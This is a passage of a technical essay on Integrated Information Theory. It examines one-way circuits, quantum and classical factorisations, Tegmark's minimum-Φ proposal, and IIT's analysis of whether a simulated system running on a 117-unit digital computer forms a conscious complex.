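where |L<sub>μ</sub>⟩ is the result of applying L<sub>μ</sub> to the entangled state. These results are orthogonal to one another, so a change in any coefficient changes the state. If R cannot signal to L, none of the coefficients can depend on ψ, which means that every R<sub>ν</sub>†R<sub>μ</sub> is a multiple of the identity.

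For μ = ν, this makes each R<sub>μ</sub> unitary, given the right normalisation. If μ and ν differ, the trace of R<sub>ν</sub>†R<sub>μ</sub> is zero, so the multiple and the product are both zero. But a product of two unitary operators cannot be zero, so there is only one term, and U is a product. Exchanging L and R gives the same result for signals in the other direction.

If a closed quantum system passes the test for being one-way, its parts are independent, so even symmetric cuts give the whole system Φ = 0. The chain of three units cannot be a counterexample because it is not closed, since A's random values must come from outside the chain and C's old value must leave it. *Isolation and Information Flow in Quantum Dynamics* (Schumacher and Westmoreland, 2012) studies how a quantum system's isolation relates to information flow.

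### The same gate, classical and quantum

The theorem has no counterpart for classical systems, even reversible ones. A CNOT gate on ordinary bits is reversible, since applying it twice restores the original values. But its target never affects its control, so a directional cut gives Φ = 0.

For qubits, the gate has two terms in the form used above:

CNOT = |0⟩⟨0| ⊗ 1 + |1⟩⟨1| ⊗ X,

where the control comes first and X flips the target. The theorem therefore implies that the target can influence the control, and a simple case shows how. Put the control in |+⟩. If the target is also in |+⟩, flipping it changes nothing, so the control stays in |+⟩. If the target is in |−⟩, flipping it multiplies the state by −1. This happens only in the branch where the control is 1, so the control changes from |+⟩ to |−⟩. A measurement of the control can distinguish these two results perfectly. The classical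 gate has no such effect because a classical bit has no relative sign to change. This is also why Albantakis and colleagues found that the two qubits exchange roles when the input changes.

*Disentangling signalling and causal influence* (2025) traces the difference to a property called "no interaction without disturbance", which roughly means that any system taking part in an interaction must be detectably disturbed. The control of a classical CNOT violates this property because it interacts without showing a disturbance. The property holds in standard quantum mechanics and in some other theories, such as quantum theory with only real numbers. Whether influence is mutual therefore depends on which process theory C one starts from.

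The same paper distinguishes influence from signalling, and concludes that the classical CNOT transmits causal influence from target to control, though it cannot carry a signal in that direction. If that is right, even the classical gate is not strictly one-way. But a directional cut detects a connection only if replacing it with noise changes some probability, so IIT's result for one-way circuits depends on signalling, not influence.

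Classical reversible systems can be one-way only in a restricted form. If there are finitely many states and R cannot signal to L, counting states shows that L must evolve reversibly by itself and that, for each state of L, the update must permute the states of R. The CNOT has this form, since its target either flips or stays the same, but the chain does not, because B and C overwrite their old values.

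### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns influence that is possible for some states, whereas Φ depends on the present state. For example, if a CNOT has its control in |0⟩ and its target in |+⟩, randomising the target leaves the control in |0⟩, and randomising the control leaves the target in |+⟩. The symmetric cut therefore changes neither qubit's concept, and Φ is zero even though the gate allows influence in both directions. The theorem also does not show that every interacting system has a positive Φ in at least one state.

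It also needs finite parts that stay the same over time. If every qubit on an infinite line passes its state to its right-hand neighbour at each step, the evolution is reversible, but the left half of the line influences the right half without being influenced by it. Influence can also go only one way between finite parts if their boundaries move. For example, if L starts with two qubits and one of them counts as part of R afterwards, influence has gone only from L to R. IIT assumes that a system has the same elements at every step, which excludes the second case but not the first.

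A more serious restriction is that the theorem applies to a closed system as a whole, while IIT tests every subsystem. Albantakis and colleagues point out that part of a unitary system need not evolve unitarily. In a ring of four qubits, each passing its state to the next, any two parts influence each other. But when IIT(Quant) tests three of the qubits, it holds the fourth in its present state, and the three form a one-way chain. A closed system can therefore contain any number of one-way candidates, and the choice of cut matters for all of them.

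Open quantum systems allow many kinds of one-way circuit. *Causal influence versus signalling for interacting quantum channels* (2023) explains that any quantum process on an open system is part of a reversible process that includes an environment. The theorem applies to that larger process, but the return influence may pass entirely through the environment, which the description of the open system leaves out. The larger process is also not unique, so the open system's T does not determine what happens in it.

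Eggeling, Schlingemann and Werner prove in *Semicausal operations are semilocalizable* that a one-way quantum process, in which R cannot signal to L, can always be carried out by acting on L first, sending a quantum message to R, and then acting on R. In *Locality and information transfer in quantum operations*, Schumacher and Westmoreland (2004) consider a similar situation, in which two systems both interact with a third but no information can pass from one of them to the other.

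The three-unit chain has a quantum version of this kind. Each step supplies A with a random qubit, moves A's old state to B and B's to C, and discards C's. If all three qubits are in state 1, Zanardi and colleagues' formula gives Φ = 1/4, because every cut destroys B's concept. Their theory therefore gives zero Φ to closed one-way quantum systems, but not to one-way quantum systems in general.

Noise can also hide a real influence. *Cyclic Quantum Causal Models* (2020) gives the example of a bit B that is 1 when exactly one of two other bits, A and C, is 1. If C is random and unobserved, changing A has no effect on the probabilities for B, although A helps to determine B every time. In IIT, A has no effect on B if C is only a source of noise inside T, but if C is an element of the system, A and C together have an effect on B with φ = 1/2. Failing to detect an influence in an open system therefore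 shows only that the system is one-way relative to what the model includes.

The 2023 paper on interacting channels proves that a unitary process, which describes a closed quantum system, has little influence in a given direction exactly when it allows little signalling in that direction. But ordinary electronic circuits are far from closed. Their gates overwrite old values, draw power and give off heat, so they constantly exchange information with their surroundings. The theorem therefore does not show that a one-way electronic circuit has hidden feedback among its own gates, and it gives no minimum value for the circuit's Φ.

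## Does the result depend on how a system is divided into parts?

Whether a system is one-way can depend on how it is divided into units. Tull and Kleiner define a system as a triple (S, D, T) of its states S, decomposition set D and time evolution T, so two systems with the same states and evolution but different decomposition sets can have different values of Φ.

### One cycle in two encodings

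Take any machine that runs through four states in a fixed cycle. One example is the earlier two-unit loop, in which X copies Y and Y takes the opposite of X's value. Another is a two-bit binary counter with the rules

b₀′ = not b₀,  b₁′ = b₁ xor b₀,

so b₀ flips at every step, and b₁ flips only when b₀ is 1.

| Step | Loop (X, Y) | Counter (b₁, b₀) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
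| 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Engineers call the loop's sequence a Gray code because only one bit changes at a time. It becomes the counter's sequence if b₁ equals X and b₀ is 1 exactly when X and Y differ.

In the counter, b₀ influences b₁ but b₁ does not influence b₀. A directional cut that blocks influence from b₁ to b₀ changes nothing, so the counter as a whole has Φ = 0. The loop has Φ = 1/2 by Kleiner and Tull's rule. In the third way of dividing the four states, with Y and b₀ as the bits, influence also runs only one way, so only one of the three divisions gives a positive Φ.

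The Φ of each of the counter's single units depends on which cuts are allowed. Each unit constrains its own past and future, so it has a concept with φ = 1/2. But a single unit has no parts to separate, so its Φ is zero under the convention adopted earlier. One could instead allow a cut that replaces a unit's influence on itself with noise. Each unit would then lose both halves of its concept, giving Φ = 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2. The counter would contain two separate one-unit experiences, each with the same Φ as the loop's single two-unit experience.

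With the symmetric cuts of IIT(Class), the counter no longer scores lower than the loop. If b₁ is 0 and b₀ is unknown, neither unit's next value is predictable, but the two next values must differ. IIT(Class) counts this correlation, so b₁ has a concept. The pair has one too, because b₁'s next value depends on both bits. A symmetric cut makes b₁ random and destroys both concepts. The counter's Φ is therefore between 1 and 5/4, depending on how one breaks ties between purviews, while the loop's is 1.

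### One-way versions of integrated machines

Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, describe a general method for finding one-way encodings. The first step is to find a way to divide the machine's states into two equal blocks so that states in the same block always move to the same block. The first bit records which block a state belongs to, and its next value depends only on its current value. The second step halves each block in the same way to get a second bit, which depends only on itself and the first. A machine with 2<sup>n</sup> states needs n steps. In the four-state cycle, the first step puts states 1 and 3 in one block and states 2 and 4 in the other, and the result is the counter.

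Their first example is the network discussed earlier for its ties, with an AND gate, A, and an OR gate, B, that each take input from both. Let D be 1 when A and B differ. Replacing A with D gives this translation:

| A, B now | A, B next | D, B now | D, B next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

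In the new version, D copies itself and B is an OR gate with inputs D and B. Influence between them runs only from D to B, so Φ = 0. Hanson and Walker report that the original version has Φ > 0 in every state. The ties described earlier weaken this contrast because they also allow Φ = 0 for the original version when both gates are off.

Their main example is a network of two XNOR gates and one XOR gate (an XNOR gate turns on when its inputs agree). The network has feedback, and Φ is positive in every state it can reach. In the one-way version, the first unit flips at every step, the second copies itself, and the third copies the second. Because the first unit neither influences the others nor is influenced by them, the one-way version as a whole would have Φ = 0 even with symmetric cuts.

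Oizumi and colleagues had already accepted that one-way "zombies" can imitate conscious systems, but an imitation might need extra hardware, in which case Φ could track how efficiently a system does its job. That explanation fails for Hanson and Walker's examples, because their one-way versions have exactly as many states as the originals and differ mathematically only in which string of bits stands for which state.

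They conclude that any measure of consciousness should give the same value to machines whose state-transition diagrams have the same shape. They also make an evolutionary argument. The only input in their examples is the passage of time, so the environment cannot favour one internal encoding over another that does the same job. Natural selection therefore cannot favour the encoding with the higher Φ for what it does. It could still favour that encoding for other reasons, such as needing less wiring, so the argument does not show that a high Φ would never evolve.

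### Machines that always need feedback

Hanson and Walker acknowledge that some machines have no one-way version of the same size. A simple example has two units, where X turns on if X and Y differ, and Y copies X. State 00 stays as it is, and the other three form a cycle:

01 → 10 → 11 → 01.

Any division into two equal blocks puts 00 with one of the cycling states. 00 then stays where it is while the other state moves to the other block, so the method fails at its first step. All three ways of dividing these four states into two bits give the same circuit with the units renamed. With IIT 3.0's repertoires and directional cuts, Φ is at least 1/4 in every state, so no choice of bits makes it zero.

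Hanson and Walker also make the stronger claim that every system with a positive Φ has a one-way counterpart with Φ = 0, if the counterpart may be larger than the original. They infer this from the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which shows how to build any finite automaton from simpler automata connected in a one-way chain. The claim is false if every unit must have two states. In a closed one-way circuit, the first unit depends only on itself, so it ends up constant or alternates with period 2. The next unit repeats with the same period or twice that period, and so on down the chain. Every period is therefore a power of two, so no one-way circuit of two-state units can run in a cycle of three.

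The theorem covers this case by allowing a building block with three states. That block has zero Φ by convention if it counts as one unit, but it needs feedback if it is built from two-state gates. Whether Hanson and Walker's general claim holds therefore depends on what counts as a unit.

### Is the division a physical fact?

As Hanson and Walker describe it, IIT's response is to identify a system's behaviour with its specific logical implementation, not with the abstract diagram. A loop and a counter, each built from two switches, are different devices even if their diagrams match, because both switches in the loop respond to each other, while one switch in the counter is unaffected by the other. IIT can consistently classify the loop as conscious and the counter as not conscious, because the theory has never included the claim that abstract computation determines experience.

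This answers the objection about two devices, but one can also describe a single device in both ways. The quantity "X and Y differ" is a definite property of the loop and is part of an accurate one-way description, so we still need a reason not to count it as a unit.

Being able to intervene on X and Y separately does not by itself select them as the parts, because one can also intervene on b₀ and b₁ separately. Flipping Y changes b₀ without changing b₁. Changing b₁ without changing b₀ is less convenient, since it requires flipping both switches. To select X and Y, one also has to say that interventions on a single switch are more basic, presumably because each switch occupies its own place.

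Noise can provide a better way to choose between the two descriptions. Suppose each switch in the loop independently takes the wrong value 1% of the time. An error in X alone makes both b₁ and b₀ wrong, which happens about 1% of the time. If errors in b₁ and b₀ were independent, both would be wrong only about 0.02% of the time. The description in terms of b₁ and b₀ therefore violates conditional independence, which version 3.0 requires of every system, while the description in terms of X and Y satisfies it. If the physical system is instead a counter whose bits have independent errors, the same requirement rules out the description in terms of X and Y.

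This test fails when the gates are perfectly deterministic, since all three descriptions then satisfy the requirement. It can also fail when the units share a source of noise, such as a power supply. It cannot be used in IIT(C), which does not require conditional independence.

One could instead try to make the choice of division irrelevant by calculating Φ for every division into two bits and applying a fixed rule. With directional cuts, the results are:

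| Rule | Device built as a loop | Device built as a counter |
|---|---|---|
| Use the physical units | 1/2 | 0 |
| Take the smallest Φ over all divisions | 0 | 0 |
| Take the largest Φ over all divisions | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The second and third rules both satisfy Hanson and Walker's demand, but the machine is conscious under one and not the other. Taking the largest value resembles how IIT chooses between time scales. It would also give a one-way counter a positive Φ, so one-way wiring would no longer guarantee Φ = 0.

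In the general theory, Φ stays the same if one renames a system's states and translates D along with them, as long as there are no ties. Hanson and Walker want Φ to stay the same even when D changes, so that it depends only on S and T. Tull and Kleiner's definition allows any of the three divisions of the four-state cycle and has no rule for choosing among them.

### Quantum systems have infinitely many divisions

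Unlike a set of four classical states, a four-dimensional quantum system can be divided into two qubits in infinitely many ways, called *factorisations*. Carroll and Singh (2020) point out in *Quantum Mereology* that applying a unitary before splitting the space can give a new factorisation. Some unitaries only change the description within each qubit, but most mix the two and produce different qubits. Quantum IIT takes the factorisation as given.

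The four-state cycle shows how much this matters. Suppose X and Y are qubits, and a unitary T takes 00 to 01, 01 to 11, 11 to 10, and 10 back to 00. T is a swap followed by a flip of one qubit. Zanardi and colleagues' formula gives Φ = 1/2 in each of the four states, the same as for the swap alone.

Now number the four states j = 0, 1, 2, 3 in the order of the cycle, and form the superpositions

|k̃⟩ = ½ Σ<sub>j</sub> i<sup>−jk</sup> |j⟩, for k = 0, 1, 2, 3.

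T only multiplies |k̃⟩ by i<sup>k</sup>. If we write k in binary as 2p + q, this factor becomes

i<sup>k</sup> = (−1)<sup>p</sup> × i<sup>q</sup>.

The first factor depends only on p and the second only on q. If p and q label two new qubits, then T acts on each separately, so Φ is zero even with symmetric cuts. Φ remains zero when the state is split along with T, because each of the original four states is also unentangled in the new factorisation.

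Relabelling the classical loop could make it one-way but could not split it into two independent bits, since two such bits cannot run in a cycle of four states. The quantum loop can be divided into two completely independent parts by changing only the factorisation, while its state and evolution stay the same.

Some evolutions cannot be separated like this. The swap and the CNOT gate each multiply three of their characteristic states by 1 and the fourth by −1, so they are the same evolution in different factorisations. If two qubits evolve independently, the four multipliers can be paired so that both pairs have the same product. Here one pair always has product 1 and the other −1, so no factorisation removes the interaction.

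### Tegmark's minimum over all factorisations

The physicist Max Tegmark asked what happens if one takes the smallest value over every factorisation. Tegmark (2014), in *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, uses a simpler Φ than version 3.0's. It measures correlation within a single state ρ, with no mechanisms or purviews. For a split into parts 1 and 2, the mutual information is

I = S(ρ₁) + S(ρ₂) − S(ρ),

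where S(ρ) is the entropy of ρ in bits, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the states of the parts. Tegmark's quantum Φ is the smallest I that any unitary change of factorisation can produce.

A Bell pair has I = 2 bits in its usual factorisation, the most that two qubits can have. But in a different factorisation, the same state is two unentangled qubits, so Φ = 0. Changing the factorisation of two perfectly correlated classical bits can likewise reduce I from 1 bit to 0.

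Tegmark finds the minimum in general by using a theorem by Jevtic, Jennings and Rudolph, which shows that a diagonal ρ can always reach it. Only the order of the eigenvalues is then left to choose. For two qubits, one arranges the four eigenvalues in a 2 × 2 table and looks for the order that makes the rows and columns as independent as possible. Tegmark's numerical search suggests that the most integrated state has eigenvalues 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. The row totals and the column totals are then both 2/3 and 1/3. Each part has an entropy of 0.918 bits and the whole has 1.585 bits, so Φ is about 0.25 bits.

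Larger systems do even worse. For qubits split into two equal halves, Tegmark finds these maximum values:

| Number of qubits | Largest Φ (bits) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.252 |
| 4 | 0.171 |
| 6 | 0.128 |
| 10 | 0.085 |
| 20 | 0.042 |

He estimates that n classical bits with a fixed division can hold about n/2 bits of integrated information when n is large. He calls the contrast an "integration paradox", because a person is clearly aware of more than a quarter of a bit. He takes it as evidence that the definition needs at least one more principle.

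The drop comes mainly from letting the division vary, and would happen without any quantum effects. By the theorem, the best factorisation only reorders the eigenvalues, and reordering the probabilities of classical states only relabels the states. For two perfectly correlated bits X and Y, replacing Y with "X and Y differ" gives a bit that is always 0, so the mutual information vanishes. Tegmark gives a similar example from classical physics, in which the three particles of a deuterium atom all interact, but the motion of the atom's centre of mass is independent of its internal motion.

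He then applies the idea to dynamics. The Hamiltonian, which determines how a closed quantum system evolves, can be written as

H = H₁ ⊗ 1 + 1 ⊗ H₂ + H₃,

where H₃ is the interaction between the parts. Tegmark proves that H₃ is smallest when the factorisation makes H diagonal. The independent qubits in the four-state example have exactly this form. In such a factorisation, a part's own Hamiltonian and its interaction with the rest pick out the same special states. Any interaction that remains tends to drive the part into a state that never changes. Tegmark calls this the "Quantum Zeno Paradox": in a world divided into maximally independent objects, all change stops. The rule that makes Φ independent of the division therefore also fails to recover the moving objects we see.

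### Can locality or decoherence choose the division?

Tegmark lists features of our world that might help solve the quantum factorisation problem, though he does not claim to have solved it. One is locality. In the standard model of particle physics, the Hamiltonian is a sum of contributions from points in space, each coupled only to its immediate neighbours. A typical change of factorisation would destroy this simple form, which makes the division of the world into regions of space special.

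This supports the idea that a switch is a better unit than "X and Y differ", because a switch is in one place. But locality does not determine how large a region counts as one unit. Tegmark notes that one can factor the electromagnetic field into independent oscillators, one for each wavelength, instead of into regions. He thinks we perceive regions because the field interacts with the rest of the world. But separating the field from the rest of the world already requires a factorisation.

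Another candidate is *decoherence*, the process by which interaction with an environment destroys most of a system's superpositions. Carroll and Singh use it to factorise a quantum system into an object and its environment, given only a Hamiltonian and an initial state. In the right factorisation, some states of the object should stay nearly unentangled with the environment, and their positions should remain predictable. The algorithm measures the growth of entanglement and the spread in position as two entropies, then looks for the factorisation that minimises the larger one. Most Hamiltonians have no factorisation that behaves classically in this way.

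IIT needs more than Carroll and Singh's method, which makes one split, between object and environment, with the size of each part fixed in advance. They expect similar considerations to apply to dividing the object further, but do not work this out. They also choose the factorisation most useful for describing classical behaviour, and say that in principle any factorisation will do. IIT's proponents want the amount of consciousness to be independent of any observer, so they would have to argue that this factorisation is also the physically correct one. The same problem arises for an idea Carroll and Singh credit to Zanardi and colleagues, which identifies subsystems with sets of observables. If the relevant observables are the ones an experimenter can measure, the division depends on the experimenter.

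In Tegmark's example, a bit in the environment might decohere about 10<sup>15</sup> times a second, while a computer's clock ticks about 10<sup>9</sup> times a second. Mixing even one environmental bit into the computer would therefore make its behaviour much less self-contained, so the best boundary around the machine is sharp. Decoherence also explains why the bits inside have definite values. But if X and Y have definite values, so does the bit that records whether they differ. Replacing Y with that bit leaves the computer's outer boundary and its definite states unchanged. Decoherence can rule out the qubits p and q, but it gives no basis for choosing between the loop and the counter.

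## What does the general theory say about a digital computer?

Proponents of IIT have worked out in detail what the theory implies for one small computer, using a model that assumes its units are logic gates. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues studied pairs of systems in which a basic stored-program computer simulates the other system exactly. Both systems consist of simple on-off units, so one can run the same calculation on each and see whether, according to the theory, identical behaviour goes with identical experience. The calculation uses version 4.0 of IIT, which identifies complexes by φ<sub>s</sub> rather than Φ.

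### The 117-unit computer

The simulated system, or target, has four units, P, Q, R and S, and the computer that simulates it has 117. The computer's data registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the present state of the simulation, and other registers hold the program, which encodes the target's transition table. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among its inputs, combines the present state with the program to find the next state. Buffer units then store the result until a clock lets the data registers change. The computer takes eight updates to simulate one step of the target.

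Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, summarise the results:

| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| φ<sub>s</sub> of the whole system | above zero | 0 |
| Complexes | one, containing all four units | 24 |
| Φ | high for a system of four units | at most 6 in each complex |

Complexes cannot overlap, so the computer's 24 have fewer than five units each on average. The result holds across the computer's states.

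The zero for the whole computer is less informative than it looks, because a clock that drives other units and receives nothing from them is enough to make the whole machine one-way in IIT's sense, even though the registers and the multiplexer feed back into each other. A brain together with a radio it is listening to would also have φ<sub>s</sub> = 0. The more important finding is that no large part of the computer forms a complex either.

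Marshall and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks, the few central components through which most of the machine's internal influence has to pass. Suppose only eight connections lead from one half of a machine to the other. In version 4.0, blocking one connection between on-off units removes at most one bit on the effect side, so blocking all eight removes at most 8 bits, however large the halves are. A set of 117 units has about 1.7 × 10<sup>35</sup> subsets, and Marshall and colleagues explain that the bottlenecks also made the calculation possible by allowing shortcuts through the search.

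A second target, WXYZ, follows Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of cells. Its cause-effect structure differs greatly from that of PQRS, but the computer's structures stay simple and much the same whichever target it simulates. They reflect the computer's wiring more than its program. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without having our experience.

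Tononi and Christof Koch had only suspected this a decade earlier, in *Consciousness* (2014). They expected a computer to break down into many small complexes because each gate has few inputs and outputs. They compared a simulated brain to a simulated giant star, which does not bend space-time around the computer running it.

Marshall and colleagues extend their result from 117 units to real computers by argument, not calculation. They say that the design could be made any size, so that it could simulate any target, and the same bottlenecks would still break it up. This is plausible for machines that send everything through a narrow channel. A processor that carries out thousands of operations in parallel would need its own analysis.

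They limit the verdict to conventional stored-program computers. Quantum computers might form large complexes, as might neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate the parallel organisation of nervous systems. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) goes further and accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious as we are.

Ordinary logic gates can also have a high Φ if they are wired in the right way. Barrett and colleagues discuss a well-known objection by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He pointed out that the Φ of a two-dimensional grid of gates, each connected to its neighbours, grows without limit as the grid gets larger, even if every gate is inactive. They reply that such a grid would have only an unchanging experience of empty space. Whether or not that makes the result acceptable, IIT's conclusion about computers applies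 only to a particular way of connecting gates, not to everything digital.

### What happens to the premises

Version 4.0 is not a generalised IIT in Kleiner and Tull's sense, so their definition does not include this calculation. But the verdict relies on five premises that one can look for in the general theory:

| Premise | Kleiner and Tull's definition | Tull and Kleiner's IIT(C) |
|---|---|---|
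| The system consists of discrete units | drops it, but allows only finitely many subsystems | allows units with a continuum of states, such as qubits, but only finitely many |
| The units' next states are conditionally independent | drops it | drops it |
| Cuts are directional | leaves it as an input | replaces them with symmetric cuts |
| The units are gates | leaves it as an input | leaves it as an input |
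| Only the level of description with the largest value counts | has no such rule | has no such rule |

Both versions keep the rule that the subsystem with the largest Φ is the conscious one. That rule compares subsystems under a single description, whereas the last premise compares different descriptions.

Dropping the requirement of discrete units does not contradict the verdict. A network of gates is still an allowed system, but so are other models of the same machine. Dropping conditional independence can greatly change the result, although this does not affect Findlay and colleagues' analysis, because deterministic gates always satisfy the condition. The gates in a physical chip, however, share a power supply and a clock signal, so their errors may be correlated, which would violate the condition.

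In a memory of *n* bits that never interact, each bit keeps its value unless a fault in the shared power supply flips all of them together, which happens with probability ε at each step. As with the earlier coin toss, version 3.0 applies to this system only if the source of the fault is modeled as another unit. That unit influences the bits but is not influenced by them, so a directional cut gives the whole system Φ = 0. The bits alone also have Φ = 0 because they do not influence one another.

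IIT(Class) accepts the bits as they are. Take any group of two or more bits and split it into two parts with separate faults. The probability that one part flips and the other does not is

φ = 2ε(1 − ε),

and this is also how far the split moves the group's repertoire. Every such group therefore has a concept. The least damaging cut isolates one bit, which destroys the concepts of all the groups that contain both that bit and some other. By Zanardi and colleagues' formula, each of them contributes φ/2, so

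Φ = (2<sup>n−1</sup> − 1) × ε(1 − ε).

Φ is about nine billion for 64 bits and a fault once in a billion steps. The same formula gives Φ = 1/2 for two qubits that swap their states. An idle memory chip would be far more conscious than a working circuit of a few gates, because of a fault that almost never happens. This is a good reason to keep requiring conditional independence for classical systems, but the general theory does not require it.

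With symmetric cuts, the argument that the 117-unit computer has zero Φ also fails, as it does for the one-way chain, because separating the clock from the rest would remove the clock's influence on the units it drives. Φ might still be low. Isolating one unit with few connections affects only the concepts that involve it or its neighbours, and that cut sets an upper limit on the Φ of the whole. Even with a low Φ, the computer could form one large, barely conscious complex instead of 24 small ones.

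### One chip, two systems

The last two premises concern how one describes the machine. In Kleiner and Tull's definition, each member of the system class models one particular physical system, with its own experiences.

An engineer might model a chip as a network of gates, while a physicist models the same chip as a quantum system. The theory treats these models as two separate inputs and assigns a separate experience to each. Its definition doesn't represent the fact that both models describe the same chip, so mathematically they are as unrelated as models of two different objects.

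IIT does not allow both experiences. According to *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024), the exclusion postulate requires a conscious system to have a definite set of units and a definite *grain*, meaning the scale of the units and their updates. A rule for choosing between the two models therefore has to come from outside Kleiner and Tull's definition.

The definition leaves the choice of subsystems open, so one could try to add the rule by declaring the gate model a subsystem of the quantum model. The search for the major complex would then compare the two models. But the definition also uses subsystems as mechanisms and purviews, so the calculation would include each gate twice, once as a gate and once as the particles that make it up. To avoid this, one would have to assign empty repertoires to the duplicates by hand.

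Even then, the comparison would need a common scale. A device that swaps two values at each step shows why:

| Description | Convention | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Two bits | version 3.0 by Kleiner and Tull's rule | 1/2 |
| Two bits | version 3.0 with the null concept | 1 |
| Two qubits | Zanardi and colleagues' formula | 1/2 |
| Two qubits | IIT(Quant) | 1 |

Either description can have the higher value, or the two can be equal, depending on which convention is chosen for the bits and which for the qubits. Taking the maximum over levels means little until the same measure applies to all of them.

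Version 4.0 measures every classical level the same way, which removes the problem for gates, registers and larger components. The problem remains at the quantum level because φ<sub>s</sub> still has no quantum counterpart.

### Intrinsic units

*Intrinsic units*, a 2024 preprint by Marshall, Mayner, Albantakis and Tononi, sets out the proponents' rule for classical levels. The rule starts from the smallest units, called micro units. Several of them can form a *macro unit*, which may also take several micro steps to update. The complex is the set of units with the largest φ<sub>s</sub> over all sets and all grains. A macro unit must itself satisfy a modified form of IIT's postulates, so a loose collection of parts does not count as a unit.

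Without this last condition, the verdict on the 117-unit computer might not hold. If we look at the computer only once every eight updates and record only what the four data registers hold, the recorded states follow one another exactly as the target's do. If these registers were the units and eight updates were one step, they would have the same transition table, cause-effect structure and Φ as the target.

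Tull and Kleiner's definition allows this description, so the general theory assigns the same computer a high Φ under one description and divides it into fragments under another. This result does not require quantum mechanics. Anyone who thinks that performing the right computation is sufficient for consciousness would choose the description with the high Φ.

Marshall and colleagues say that the computer does not reproduce the target's structure at larger grains either, because its intrinsic units do not correspond to its function and the bottlenecks remain. The difficulty appears when one tries to build the four units. The registers do not act on each other directly, since each register's next value depends on the program, the multiplexer and the clock. If these shared components belong to one unit, the other three lack them. If they belong to none, they are part of the background, which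 IIT normally holds fixed, and the registers cannot change while the clock is fixed.

This is a principled reason to reject the four-register description, and it does not depend on an observer's interests. It also means that the verdict relies heavily on the intrinsic-units rule. The 24 small complexes at the level of gates show that the computer is fragmented at that grain, but the rule is still needed to exclude the grain at which the computer matches its target.

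Adding the rule to the general theory would take more than one new condition. Tull and Kleiner's systems come with their decompositions already specified, whereas proponents want to derive the units from the theory. The rule would require maps from finer systems to coarser ones, a test for whether each coarse unit is integrated, and a finest system to start from. In a network of gates, the gates can be the finest units, but a quantum system has infinitely many possible factorisations, and a continuous field has no smallest parts.

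### Does the verdict have to wait for physics?

Proponents of IIT hold that a different formalism would not remove a computer's bottlenecks, because these are facts about its causal structure. Marshall and colleagues define physical existence as cause-effect power, which one establishes by manipulating units and observing what follows. For them, a transition table obtained this way already describes the physical system in the sense that matters to IIT. They regard the theory as neither explicitly classical nor explicitly quantum, and expect space and time to emerge from regularities in cause-effect structure.

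The bottleneck argument depends less on the details of the formula than the figure of 24 complexes does. Any measure of how much is lost by cutting a few connections will tend to give a low value to a machine with few connections between its parts. But the argument assumes that influence travels only along the wires in the diagram. In a physical chip, neighbouring wires also affect each other slightly, and all the gates share a power supply. With directional cuts, weak feedback added only ε²/2 to the Φ of the three-unit chain, which suggests that such small influences need not matter, but the memory example suggests the opposite for IIT(Class).

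Marshall and colleagues, who are proponents of the theory, write that cause-effect structures need not conform to spatial locality. They therefore cannot justify treating a switch as a unit by its location alone, and have to rely on φ<sub>s</sub> and the intrinsic-units rule.

Barrett and colleagues think that IIT needs a new formulation before it can apply to real physical systems. In 2014 Adam Barrett proposed basing it on fields, especially the electromagnetic field, which can have complex configurations. Neurons would then matter because they shape the brain's field. By the same reasoning, a chip's transistors would matter because they shape the field in and around the chip. A gate diagram does not describe that field, so its low Φ would not settle whether the chip is conscious.

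Their objection about memory also applies to computers, even though engineers design clocked circuits so that the registers at one tick determine the registers at the next. IIT also requires considering other descriptions of the same circuit. If we record only whether the two-bit counter from earlier is in the first or second half of its cycle, we get 0, 0, 1, 1, repeating. A 0 is followed by 1 if the entry before it was 0, and by 0 if the entry before it was 1, so the present entry alone does not determine the next.

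In this example, IIT can treat the two hidden states as equally likely because the counter has only finitely many states. The same method works for any coarse description of a finite network of gates. It fails if the gates are a coarse description of something with infinitely many states, such as a chip made of continuous fields.

According to Barrett and colleagues, nobody has run the algorithm for calculating Φ on a realistic model of any physical system, including a computer. Findlay and colleagues' model consists of 117 logical units that update in discrete steps, and it does not include voltages, heat or transistors. Barrett and colleagues add that nobody has investigated how to search all the possible ways of dividing up space, time and states. For a real computer, that search would also have to include candidates that extend beyond its case.

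Noise is another physical detail that might matter. Marshall and colleagues now say that indeterminism is essential to a system's intrinsic cause-effect power, because the system needs a range of alternative states available to it. If so, a perfectly deterministic computer would lack something IIT requires, whatever its wiring. But a deterministic target system would lack it too, so the comparison between them would have to be recalculated with noisy units. Marshall and colleagues plan to add noise to both systems when they study neuromorphic machines. IIT's result for a real chip might then depend on the chip's rare errors.

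The unfinished search over levels affects IIT's claims about brains as much as its claims about computers. To show that a computer has no large complex, one must rule one out at every level of description. The claim that a brain has one depends on neurons or groups of neurons having a larger φ<sub>s</sub> than the molecules inside them. If the finest level always had the largest φ<sub>s</sub>, a brain might also break up into tiny complexes. Proponents can test their assumption about neurons in people, because IIT predicts that the grain of the relevant units should match the finest differences in space and time that we can perceive. We have no independent evidence of what a computer perceives, if anything, so for computers the choice of level has to come from the theory alone.
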